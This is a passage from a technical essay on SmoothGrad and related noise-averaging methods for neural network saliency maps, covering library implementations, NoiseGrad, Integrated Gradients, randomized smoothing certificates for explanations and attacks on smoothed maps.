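In Captum the problem comes from combining `NoiseTunnel` with `Saliency`. `NoiseTunnel` adds the noise and by default averages the chosen method's outputs. `Saliency`, the plain gradient method, returns absolute values unless the user sets `abs=False`. Without that setting, VarGrad gives the variance of the absolute gradient, which is $(0, 0, 0)$ for the three-feature function because the absolute slope for $x_2$ is 3 at every copy. Setting `abs=False` gives the expected $(2, 0, 0)$ for SmoothGrad and $(0, 9, 0)$ for VarGrad. SmoothGrad-squared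 is the same either way.

Captum's default noise is also in input units. A standard deviation of 1.0 is 100 percent of the range for pixels that run from 0 to 1, and about 21 percent for ImageNet pixels after the usual preprocessing. Five copies are few at either noise level. If a value in a signed map has a true mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across noisy copies, about 95 percent of the expected square of its five-copy average would come from sampling error.

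Other libraries offer the versions under separate names. Xplique's *SquareGrad* averages the squares, and its *VarGrad* divides by $n-1$ where Captum divides by $n$. This makes its VarGrad values 2 percent larger than Captum's at 50 copies and 25 percent larger at five, without changing their ranking. Interpreto, which offers *SquareGrad* for language models, describes the method as computing a variance but gives a procedure that averages squares. Its page on VarGrad cites a paper about an unrelated method of the same name that reduces noise in the training of probabilistic models.

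A study that reports only "SmoothGrad" and the name of a library can leave readers unsure what the study's maps show. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) avoids this by treating SmoothGrad with and without squaring, and with and without multiplication by the input, as separate methods. If a library's documentation is unclear, running its SmoothGrad on $2x_1 + 3|x_2|$ with a few hundred noisy copies will usually reveal which version it computes.

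## Noise averaging around other methods and in other places

SmoothGrad can be applied to any base method that turns an input into a map, by running the method on noisy copies of the input and averaging the results. With the plain gradient, this gives the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed model, but with other base methods the average can be harder to interpret. Researchers have also added noise to the network's weights instead of the input. In language models, input noise has to be added to the vectors that represent words.

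### When the average explains the smoothed model

Averaging a method's maps over noisy copies of an input gives the map it would produce for the smoothed model if the method meets two conditions. First, its map for an average of models must be the average of its maps for those models. Second, shifting the model and the input together must leave the map unchanged. These conditions are enough because the smoothed model is an average of shifted copies of the original.

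The gradient meets both. Gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, fails the second. If $g_i$ is the derivative for pixel $i$, the covariance form of the smoothed gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(x_i+\varepsilon_i)\,g_i(x+\varepsilon)] = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_\sigma}{\partial x_i} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 S_\sigma}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The first term is the method's value for the smoothed model, and the second comes from curvature. A pixel with value 0 always gets 0 from the plain method but can get a nonzero value from the average. Multiplying the finished SmoothGrad map by the clean image avoids the second term.

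Guided Backprop depends on the network's layers, not just the function they compute, so its map of the smoothed model is undefined. Averaging its maps over noisy copies of an input therefore does not give a map of the smoothed model.

### Integrated Gradients

For an input $x$ and a reference image $b$, called the baseline, the formula for Integrated Gradients is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

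Its attributions add up to $S(x)-S(b)$, a property called completeness. After noise averaging, their sum depends on what happens to the baseline.

If the baseline stays fixed, the attributions for one noisy copy add up to $S(x+\varepsilon)-S(b)$. With many copies, the average therefore adds up to

$$S_\sigma(x) - S(b),$$

which compares the smoothed model at the input with the original model at the baseline. The noise grows along the path, from nothing at the baseline to its full level at the input.

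If the baseline moves by the same noise as the input, the whole path shifts and $x_i-b_i$ doesn't change. The average is then exactly the Integrated Gradients map of the smoothed model, and it adds up to

$$S_\sigma(x) - S_\sigma(b).$$

Take $f(x)=2x_1+3|x_2|$ with the input $(1,0)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Plain Integrated Gradients returns $(2,0)$. Averaging over noisy copies with a fixed baseline gives $(2,\ 0.24)$, because the noise $\varepsilon_2$ makes $x_2$ nonzero in each copy and adds $3|\varepsilon_2|$ to its attribution. Shifting the baseline by the same noise as the input gives $(2,0)$. A program that adds noise only to the input keeps the baseline fixed, so it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature whose original value equals its baseline value.

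Averaging also multiplies the computation. With 50 noisy copies and 200 path steps, one map takes 10,000 forward and backward passes. Drawing fresh noise at every path step gives more independent noise samples for the same number of passes. With a shifted baseline, the result is still right on average, but the attributions from a single run no longer add up exactly.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tests noise averaging on several path methods with a budget of 200 passes, comparing 10 noisy copies of 20 steps each with 200 steps and no noise. For Integrated Gradients, averaging reduced Max Sensitivity, the largest change in the map under small random changes to the image, by 37 to 72 percent across all six networks. But Max Sensitivity is not divided by the size of the map, so it improves automatically when values shrink through cancellation. A relative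 measure that does divide by the map's size improved on the three transformers but got worse on the three convolutional networks, rising from 30 to 141 on ResNet101.

The paper's proposed method, ERIG, divides the change in the score at each path step among the pixels. The weights are a softmax of the squared gradients divided by a temperature, and a higher temperature makes them more even. Adding noise averaging made ERIG less stable on four of the six networks by both measures. For ViT-Base, Max Sensitivity rose from 0.0003 to 0.0023. Yet the estimated pixel-to-pixel noise in the maps fell at least 50-fold on every network. The paper calls the two kinds of smoothing complementary, which fits the cleaner maps better than the stability results. Some of the lost stability may come from using only 10 noisy copies or from cutting the path to 20 steps.

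### Adding a constant to the input

Averaging can remove the jumps in a base method's maps, but it can't repair a poor choice of reference point. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first takes pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift. The two networks have identical weights, outputs and gradients on corresponding images.

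Gradient maps and Guided Backprop maps were the same for both networks, but gradient-times-input maps differed. Integrated Gradients maps matched with a black baseline but differed with a baseline of zeros. Averaging over noisy copies of the input did not change any of these results.

The algebra shows why more noise or more copies would not help. If the shift is $m$, the averaged gradient-times-input maps of the two networks differ by

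$$m_i\,\frac{\partial S_\sigma}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the digit experiment $m_i=-1$ everywhere, so the difference is the SmoothGrad map itself with its sign reversed.

The two Integrated Gradients maps disagree partly by definition, because zero means black for the first network and white for the second, so the maps compare the digit with different images. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the inputs by a checkerboard, and then even the black baseline produced a map with a checkerboard in it. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline as well would restore the original map, but this requires knowing about the shift.

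### Noise on the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, left the input alone and perturbed the network. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{NG}}$.
2. Multiply each weight by its number to get a slightly different network.
3. Compute the base method's map of the clean input for that network.
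4. Repeat with new numbers and average the maps.

When the base method is the plain gradient, NoiseGrad estimates the gradient of the average score over the perturbed networks. It therefore explains an ensemble of networks near the trained one. Bykov and colleagues interpret this ensemble as a crude approximation to a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over the networks that fit the training data.

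Noise on the first layer's weights resembles input noise. A hidden unit receives $\sum_i w_i\eta_i x_i$, where $\eta_i$ is the random multiplier, so each pixel's contribution varies in proportion to $w_i x_i$. Pixels with value 0 contribute no noise, whereas SmoothGrad adds noise of the same scale to every pixel. Each hidden unit also gets its own noise.

They set the noise level by its effect on accuracy, aiming for a relative drop of about 5 percent:

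$$1-\frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\sigma)-\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)}{\mathrm{ACC}(0)-\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)} \approx 0.05.$$

Here $\mathrm{ACC}(\infty)$ is the accuracy of guessing. For a classifier with ten equally common classes and 98 percent accuracy, the target is 93.6 percent. This rule doesn't depend on how the maps look, unlike choosing noise by eye.

The rule comes from a hypothesis about SmoothGrad. Bykov and colleagues found that input noise of 10 to 20 percent moved images across the decision boundary and lowered accuracy significantly. They proposed that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from near this boundary, where the model is steepest. This makes sense for a class probability, which changes fastest when two classes are close, but a raw class score need not be steepest there.

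FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input. It draws several perturbed networks and several noisy inputs, computes a map for every pair and averages the maps. Ten of each, or 100 maps, were enough in the paper's experiments. The paper recommends halving both noise levels, but its appendix fixes the input noise at 10 percent and adjusts the weight noise until the combined accuracy drop is 5 percent.

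The main test used handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so that the background carried no information about the class. The figures below are averages over 256 images for a small ResNet, with the gradient as the base method.

| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness correlation | Max Sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.63 |
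| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.53 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.58 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

Localisation is the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall in a box around the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation, over repeated trials that each black out 32 pixels, between the drop in the model's score and the sum of those pixels' attributions. FusionGrad cut Max Sensitivity by 80 percent, but its gain in faithfulness was small compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.15). SmoothGrad improved faithfulness by only 0.005. On 250 ImageNet photographs, the faithfulness correlation was close to zero for every method, rising from 0.021 for the gradient to 0.041 for FusionGrad.

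The benefit also depends on the base method. On the digits, input noise barely changed the Max Sensitivity of Integrated Gradients (from 0.056 to 0.059), while weight noise reduced it to 0.017. For GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses random baselines, input noise made localisation worse.

NoiseGrad is slower than SmoothGrad because a network usually has more weights than an image has pixels. On a ResNet-18 with 100 samples, it took about 7.5 times as long as SmoothGrad when both were used with the gradient, and twice as long when both were used with Integrated Gradients.

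### Smooth Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ makes a coarse map by summing the feature maps of a convolutional layer, with weights computed from derivatives of the class score. *A Step Towards Exposing Bias in Trained Deep Convolutional Neural Network Models* (Omeiza, 2019) describes a smoothed version that averages the first, second and third derivatives over noisy copies of the input, then uses these averages in the ratio that sets the weights. Since a ratio of averages generally differs from an average of ratios, the result is not the average of the copies' Grad-CAM++ maps.

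Omeiza judged the maps by eye on a few images and found them sharper, with more of the object highlighted. The suggested way to choose the noise level is to vary it until the map looks satisfactory, so how good the final map looks is weak evidence for the method.

### Soft gates with and without noise

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, try to get the effect of averaging from a single backward pass. They leave the network's predictions unchanged but soften the ReLU gates in that pass, replacing the usual 0 or 1 with $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where $z$ is the unit's input and $\tau=0.6$. They also soften max-pooling.

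For a network with one hidden layer, this is almost the exact SmoothGrad formula, in which unit $j$ has the gate $\Phi(z_j/(\sigma\lVert w_j\rVert))$. The two maps are equal if $\sigma\lVert w_j\rVert=\tau$ for every unit. In deeper networks, the justification relies on the strong assumption that nearby units vary independently.

Running this method, SoftPullback, on noisy copies therefore smooths the gates twice. The scores below are for ResNet50 on ImageNet images.

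| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Max Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 0.241 | 0.952 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.331 | 0.639 |
| SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.389 | 0.119 |
| SoftPullback with noise averaging | 8.1 | 0.326 | 0.220 |

Infidelity measures how badly the map predicts the change in the score when patches of the image change. Noise averaging improved the gradient on all three measures but made SoftPullback worse on all three. On VGG, an older convolutional network, noise slightly improved SoftPullback's infidelity, from 16.3 to 14.0, but again worsened the other two measures. Once the gates are soft, extra noise seems to blur the map more than it helps. SoftPullback is also much faster, taking 0.1 seconds for a batch of 10 images in Satkiewicz and colleagues' tests, compared with 2.6 seconds for SmoothGrad.

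### Which pixels of a training image mattered

One can also differentiate something other than a class score. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* presents a method for finding which parts of a training image influenced the prediction for a test image. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for each image. The cosine similarity between the two gradients measures how much training on one image would help with the other. Differentiating this similarity with respect to the training image's pixels gives a map, which the method averages over noisy copies.

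The researchers tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, averaging over 30 noisy copies with noise of 0.05 of the normalized range. They kept only the top-ranked pixels of one image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network on the result for one step. When they kept 20 percent of the pixels, the loss on the other image fell by 0.078, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept random pixels. At 70 percent, the difference was no longer clear. The maps do locate influential pixels, but the test doesn't show that averaging helped, because it compares the maps with random choices and not with unsmoothed maps.

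For ReLU networks, these maps are also not the gradient of a smoothed influence score, because averaging derivatives leaves out jumps in the cosine similarity. These jumps occur when a hidden unit switches on and the gradient with respect to its incoming weights goes abruptly from zero to a nonzero value.

Noise averaging also can't remove a pattern that stays in the same place in every copy. The maps for a vision transformer still showed its grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches after averaging over 20 copies.

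### Noise on word embeddings

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so one can't add Gaussian noise to it directly. But the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and one can add noise to that. The average gradient is then the gradient of a smoothed model whose inputs are embeddings.

The noisy embeddings generally don't match any token, so the network receives inputs that can't occur in real text. The usual noise levels are also large relative to the embeddings. If an embedding has 4,096 roughly normally distributed values, their range is about seven standard deviations, so noise at 10 percent of the range is about 70 percent as long as the embedding.

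Even so, this noise rarely turns one word into another. If embeddings are about equally long and unrelated words point in unrelated directions, the noisy vector lies 0.7 embedding lengths from its own word and about 1.6 from any unrelated one. In "the film was not good", the noisy copies of "not" stay around "not" and never become "very". The map shows how the score responds to movements around the embedding of "not", which can differ a great deal from the effect of deleting or replacing the word.

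Each token also has thousands of derivatives, which have to be reduced to a single number. Taking the length of the averaged gradient accumulates the sampling errors of all its entries. If each of 4,096 entries has a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 between copies, the length after 50 copies is still about 9. Multiplying the averaged gradient by the clean embedding, entry by entry, and summing the products keeps the sign and lets these errors partly cancel. But the result depends on the choice of zero point, as in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, and a zero embedding has no obvious meaning in a language.

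To learn how the model responds to other sentences, one can randomly replace or mask tokens and compare the average score with and without a given word. This also smooths the model, but it averages over texts instead of embeddings and needs no gradients. NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights, leaves the text intact if the embedding table stays fixed, and Bykov and colleagues named language as a possible next use for it.

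## Randomized smoothing and certified explanations

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the predicted class. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and predicts from the average output. SmoothGrad differentiates the same kind of average. Smoothing also allows a certificate, which is a proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the prediction. Researchers have since extended these certificates to sensitivity maps.

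### The smoothed classifier and its radius

In the hard version, each noisy copy counts as one vote for the class the network predicts, and the class with the most votes wins. The soft version averages the class probabilities instead, which can give a different result. For example, if a two-class network gives "gazelle" probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 on three copies, gazelle wins the vote by two to one but has an average probability of 0.37.

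Either way, every class gets an average score between 0 and 1. Let $p_1$ be the highest score and $p_2$ the second highest. The prediction then stays the same for every input within the distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$. Kaur and colleagues credit this result to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved it in 2019 for the hard version.

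The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.64 could alter one value by 0.64. The same change spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would alter each value by 0.0016, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

One can derive the radius from the covariance form of the smoothed gradient. Let $h$ be the network's output for one class, let $p$ be its average over the noise, and let $u$ be a direction of unit length. The slope of the average in that direction is

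$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,[(u\cdot\varepsilon)\,h(x+\varepsilon)].$$

For a given $p$, this slope is largest when $h$ is 1 on the copies whose noise points furthest along $u$ and 0 on the rest, where it equals $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$. Dividing by $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ gives the rate at which $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes, so that rate is at most $1/\sigma$. Moving the input by a distance $r$ therefore lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_2)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ each, and the two can't become equal before $r = R$. The certificate thus follows from a limit on the length of the smoothed model's gradient, the vector that SmoothGrad estimates when applied to class probabilities.

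The worst case is a flat decision boundary. If it lies at distance $r$ from the input, then $p_1 = \Phi(r/\sigma)$ and the formula returns exactly $r$, so no method can certify a larger radius from $p_1$ and $p_2$ alone. With a curved boundary, the true safe distance may be larger than the certified radius.

In practice one has to estimate $p_1$ and $p_2$ from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, then $p_1$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.75. Raising the radius to 1.9 would take 100,000 copies, all with the same label.

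### What the certificate doesn't cover

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) used the link between the two methods to compute the gradients of a smoothed ResNet-50, by running SmoothGrad on the unsmoothed network. But randomized smoothing deploys the smoothed model, while people normally use SmoothGrad to explain a network they deploy unsmoothed.

The certificate does not cover the unsmoothed network. A network might label almost every noisy copy of a photograph "gazelle" but give a different label in a thin region next to the original. Random noise would seldom land in that region, so $p_1$ would be close to 1 and the certified radius would be large. An attacker could still fool the unsmoothed network by searching for that region.

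SmoothGrad is also usually applied to a network trained on clean images. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves a photograph by a distance of about 194, so people who use randomized smoothing generally train the network on noisy images first. Even then, more noise makes the smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate.

SmoothGrad also normally differentiates the raw class score, but the proof requires outputs between 0 and 1. If one noisy copy in a thousand has a score of 10,000, that copy alone adds 10 to the average. A large lead in average score therefore doesn't yield a certificate of this kind.

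### Pictures made by following the averaged gradient

When a network is adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples, repeatedly changing an image along the network's gradient for a class makes the image look like that class. With an ordinary network, the image only becomes grainier. Kaur and colleagues asked whether smoothed classifiers share this property of adversarially trained networks.

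They used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs and smoothed it with $\sigma = 0.5$. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 steps along the averaged logit gradient described earlier, keeping the result within a distance of 40 of the original. The images came to resemble the target class. When they started from random blurry images instead, the results were recognisable but often incoherent. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

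The certificate can't explain these pictures, because a distance of 40 is more than 60 times the radius of 0.64 in the example above. Training on noise offers a better explanation. Suppose the network has learned to classify noisy images perfectly. For a noisy image $z$ made from an unknown clean image $x$, the gradient of its log-probability for class $c$ is then

$$\nabla_z \log p(c\mid z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid z, c] - \mathbb{E}[x\mid z]}{\sigma^2}.$$

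The first average is over the clean images of class $c$ that could lie behind $z$, and the second is over clean images of every class. Their difference shows what would make the image more typical of class $c$. With a lot of noise, the clean image is so uncertain that this difference can contain a whole object, while with little noise it contains only details. Kaur and colleagues found that the procedure tended to produce a single object at high noise levels and to scatter features of the class over the image at low levels. Because they differentiated the raw score instead of the log-probability, and a real network only approximates the ideal classifier, the formula explains this tendency but not the exact pictures.

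Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, also trace the effect to training. They showed that training with a little Gaussian noise adds a term to the loss that aligns the network's gradient with the gradient of the data's density. However, the term has the wrong sign to explain the pictures by itself, because it pushes the gradient for a class towards images that are less common in that class. Pang and colleagues do not present their explanation as conclusive.

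The experiment supports the idea that robust classifiers in general have gradients people can recognise. It doesn't show that averaging reveals such gradients in an ordinary network, because the ordinary network in the comparison had neither noise training nor averaging. Testing an ordinary network with averaged gradients and a noise-trained network with plain ones would separate the effects of training and averaging. Training may matter a good deal, since the images were only slightly less developed when each step used a single noisy copy. One terrier, for example, had fewer ears. But 300 steps with fresh noise also average over many copies, so this result doesn't settle the question. The researchers judged all the pictures by eye.

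### Certifying the brightest pixels

An attacker can change a saliency map without changing the predicted class, so a stable prediction doesn't ensure a stable explanation. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) adapts randomized smoothing to limit how much such an attack can change the map.

They measured the damage by the top-K overlap, the number of pixel values among the $K$ brightest in both the original map and the map of the altered image. Their certificate is a lower limit on this overlap that holds for every alteration of size at most $\rho$. It applies to any map whose values lie between 0 and 1 on every noisy copy.

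The first step compares two pixels. By the argument used to derive the classifier's radius, an alteration can lower one pixel's average by at most $\rho/\sigma$ on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale and raise the other's by at most the same amount. If the brighter pixel's average is higher by $2\rho/\sigma$ on that scale, it stays higher after the alteration.

The second step turns these comparisons into a guaranteed overlap. Suppose $K = 100$ and the 60th brightest pixel is certain to stay ahead of the 140th. Then at least 60 of the original top 100 remain in the top 100. If fewer remained, there would be at least 41 newcomers, and at least one of them must originally have ranked 141st or lower. But the 60 brightest pixels are all certain to stay ahead of that newcomer, so all 60 would still be in the top 100, which is a contradiction. In general, the guaranteed overlap is the largest $i$ for which the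 $i$-th brightest pixel is certain to stay ahead of the $(2K-i)$-th.

Sampling error enters twice, because one pixel's average may be overestimated and the other's underestimated. For $q$ noisy copies, $n$ pixel values and confidence $p$, the error allowance is

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}.$$

For a colour photograph with $n = 150{,}528$, $c$ is 0.395 at 95 percent confidence with the usual 50 copies. Even with a negligible alteration, one pixel would have to lead another by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, $c$ falls to 0.031 and the required lead to about 0.06.

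This still wasn't enough for SmoothGrad. To keep its values between 0 and 1, Levine and colleagues took the absolute gradient on each noisy copy and divided it by the largest value in that copy's map. When a few gradients are very large, this leaves nearly all the other values close to zero, where the leads are tiny. The certificates for this "scaled SmoothGrad" stayed close to worthless, and the best certificate for the squared version guaranteed only 0.023 percent of the top pixels. The allowance $c$ weakens the certificates further because it is calculated as if values could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which overstates the error for values that stay near zero.

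### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Levine and colleagues solved the problem by replacing gradient values with ones and zeros before averaging. On each noisy copy, Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the largest tenth (or another chosen fraction) of the absolute gradients to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's value in the final map is the share of copies on which its gradient was in the top tenth, and these shares can spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

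Take a pixel with a share of 0.70, $\sigma = 0.2$ and an alteration of size $\rho = 0.03$.

| Noisy copies | Error allowance $c$ | The pixel is certain to stay ahead of pixels with shares up to |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.395 | none |
| 8,192 | 0.031 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.59 |

A relaxed version sets only the top 1 percent of gradients to 1, scales the next 9 percent in proportion, and sets the rest to 0. Its certificates were almost as good as those of the fully sparsified map, but without the cap on the top 1 percent they were nearly worthless again, which shows that much of the difficulty came from extreme values. Smilkov and colleagues had used the same cap for display.

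To certify that an individual pixel stays in the top 20 percent of a sparsified map, one can set the largest 10 percent of values on each copy to 1 and check that the pixel is among them on at least half of the copies. This works because the shares in the map add up to the number of ones per copy, so at most twice that many pixels can have a share of one half or more. The check is sufficient with unlimited copies and an alteration much smaller than the noise.

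The ImageNet certificates cover alterations of size 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An alteration of that size can change 58 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness step each. The guarantee also applies to the difference between the computed map and the exact average for the altered image, so a second map computed from a finite number of noisy copies can differ by more.

A map with a weak certificate can still be hard to attack. When Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, the relaxed sparsified map was much more robust than SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-squared was about as robust as the relaxed map, even though its own certificate is negligible.

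### Certificates for individual pixels

A doctor can't tell from an overlap of 60 percent whether the highlighted spot on a scan is among the stable 60 percent. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify each pixel separately. For any base method, they mark the top $K$ percent of pixels on each noisy copy as important and the rest as unimportant. They certify a pixel if, with statistical confidence, it gets the same mark on more than 75 percent of the copies, and otherwise leave it undecided. The certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or 0.10 for their noise level of 0.15. When the base method is the absolute gradient, the average of these marks over the copies is Sparsified SmoothGrad.

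The tests covered 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers on 100 photographs. Plain input gradients yielded almost no certified pixels. The best overall results came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the classifier's score, and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules.

The share of certified pixels can be a misleading measure of quality. Suppose a method returns new random noise for every copy. With $K = 10$, each pixel is unimportant on 90 percent of the copies, so given enough copies the procedure certifies the whole image as unimportant. With $K = 50$, it certifies nothing. Anani and colleagues also measured whether the certified important pixels lay on the right object, a test that a blank map can't pass.

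Gaussian certificates are poorly suited to another common question, whether the prediction survives hiding or revealing parts of the image. Blacking out a white patch of 16 by 16 pixels moves a colour image a distance of about 28, far beyond any radius above. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) instead averages over copies with random features switched off, and proves that additive noise can't provide the guarantee needed. In a test on 250 ImageNet photographs, switching features off also gave more stable predictions than adding uniform noise.

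### Attacks on smoothed maps

Most tests, including Wang and colleagues' tests of SmoothGrad, find that smoothing makes maps harder to manipulate. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), the attacker tried to turn an image's map into a chosen target map. Over 100 attempts, SmoothGrad maps were harder to manipulate than plain gradient maps, even though the attacks were aimed directly at the SmoothGrad maps. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) reports a similar advantage for most of its models.

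The result depends on how one measures damage to the map. Take $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$ and move the input from $(0.50,\ 0.49)$ to $(0.49,\ 0.50)$. The plain gradient switches from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad changes only from about $(0.53,\ 0.47)$ to $(0.47,\ 0.53)$. Its map moves about 1/18 as far as the plain gradient, but the top-ranked pixel changes in both maps.

This may be why *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) found that smoothing didn't always improve robustness as measured by top-K overlap and rank correlation. Smoothing helped on a standard CIFAR-10 network, but smoothed and unsmoothed maps were about equally robust on networks already trained to resist attacks on their explanations. The paper attributes its disagreement with earlier work to that work's use of distance as the measure.

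Training the classifier to be robust is an alternative to smoothing the map, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes from the literature that robust models have more robust explanations. Levine and colleagues found an exception on MNIST, where adversarial training for classification barely helped against an attack on the map. The top-K overlap was 58.5 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for an ordinary network. Penalising changes in the map during training raised the overlap above 80 percent.

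*On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) found that smoothed maps mainly resist additive attacks, which add a small perturbation to the pixel values. Attacks that combined additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate the maps. A certificate based on distance doesn't rule this out, because two images that look the same can be far apart. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel produces an image at a distance of about 19 from the original.

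### Why a stable map can be wrong

A certificate guarantees only that a map is stable, and even a blank map is stable. Anani and colleagues found that gradient and Guided Backprop maps computed at a ResNet-18's last spatial layer had a very high share of certified pixels, but were almost constant grids that located the right object no better than chance. At the input layer, the plain gradient had almost no certified pixels, but the few it had localised the object well.

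More smoothing can also make a map more stable but less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) increased SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST. The maps' sensitivity to small input changes fell throughout, but their infidelity fell at first and then rose, so the most stable maps were not the most faithful.

A faithful map sometimes has to change. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, criticise the usual tests for largely ignoring differences in the model's output between the two inputs. They want a measure that exposes weaknesses in the explanation method rather than the network. But comparing outputs is not always enough. In the example with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the score is 0.50 at both inputs, but it responds only to $x_1$ at the first and only to $x_2$ at the second, so the plain gradient's abrupt switch is correct.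 SmoothGrad's steadier map accurately describes the smoothed model, but anyone who read it as a map of the original function would wrongly conclude that both pixels matter about equally at each input.

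## Whether averaging removes noise or part of what the model computes

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle in raw gradient maps comes from "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives", though they allowed that it might describe the network correctly. Written out in steps, the argument for smoothing is:

1. The derivatives of the class score fluctuate when the image changes by amounts too small for people to see.
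2. These fluctuations carry no information about the decision.
3. Averaging over noisy copies removes the fluctuations and keeps the rest.
4. The average is therefore more faithful to the network than the raw gradient.

### How far the averaging reaches

Derivatives fluctuate, as the 2017 plot for a single pixel showed and as Bansal and colleagues found when they added noise to images. But the plot used invisible noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the usual setting for maps is 10 to 20 percent, which is plainly visible. Averaging over noise about half as large as a ripple's wavelength shrinks the ripple to 1 percent of its height. Noise of 0.01 is therefore enough to remove ripples that repeat every 0.02 along one pixel's brightness scale, and noise of 0.15 removes ripples that repeat every 0.3. At 0.15, the argument that averaging only removes noise holds only if fluctuations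 are uninformative even when they extend over almost a third of the range from black to white.

One argument for the larger noise level is that it hardly changes averages over broad areas of the image. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, so independent noise with standard deviation 0.15 moves the patch's average brightness by only about $0.15/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.005$. If a network responds to the average brightness of patches, the smoothed model responds in nearly the same way. This is also true for a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, provided the network adds up their values. Averaging mainly flattens responses that switch on and off within a narrow range of a few pixels' values.

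### Do the fluctuations carry information?

The best evidence that the fine spatial detail in gradient maps isn't part of what the model computes comes from Muzellec and colleagues, who concluded that it is noise. They removed this detail, which is a different operation from averaging over noisy images, and used what was left to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes. The predictions were nearly as good as with the full gradient, and better than with a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random numbers.

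The detail can't be uninformative about every change, however. Let the gradient be $g = l + h$, where $l$ is the part the filter keeps and $h$ is the part it removes. With a sharp cut-off the two parts are perpendicular, so moving the image a small distance $t$ along $h$ changes the score by about

$$t\,(g\cdot h) = t\,\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

which is positive whenever the filter has removed anything. An adversarial attack could use this direction. The claim that survives is that ordinary photographs seldom differ from one another in this way.

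The detail that max-pooling adds appears even in an untrained network, but it is part of what the network computes, because max-pooling outputs the largest value in each patch.

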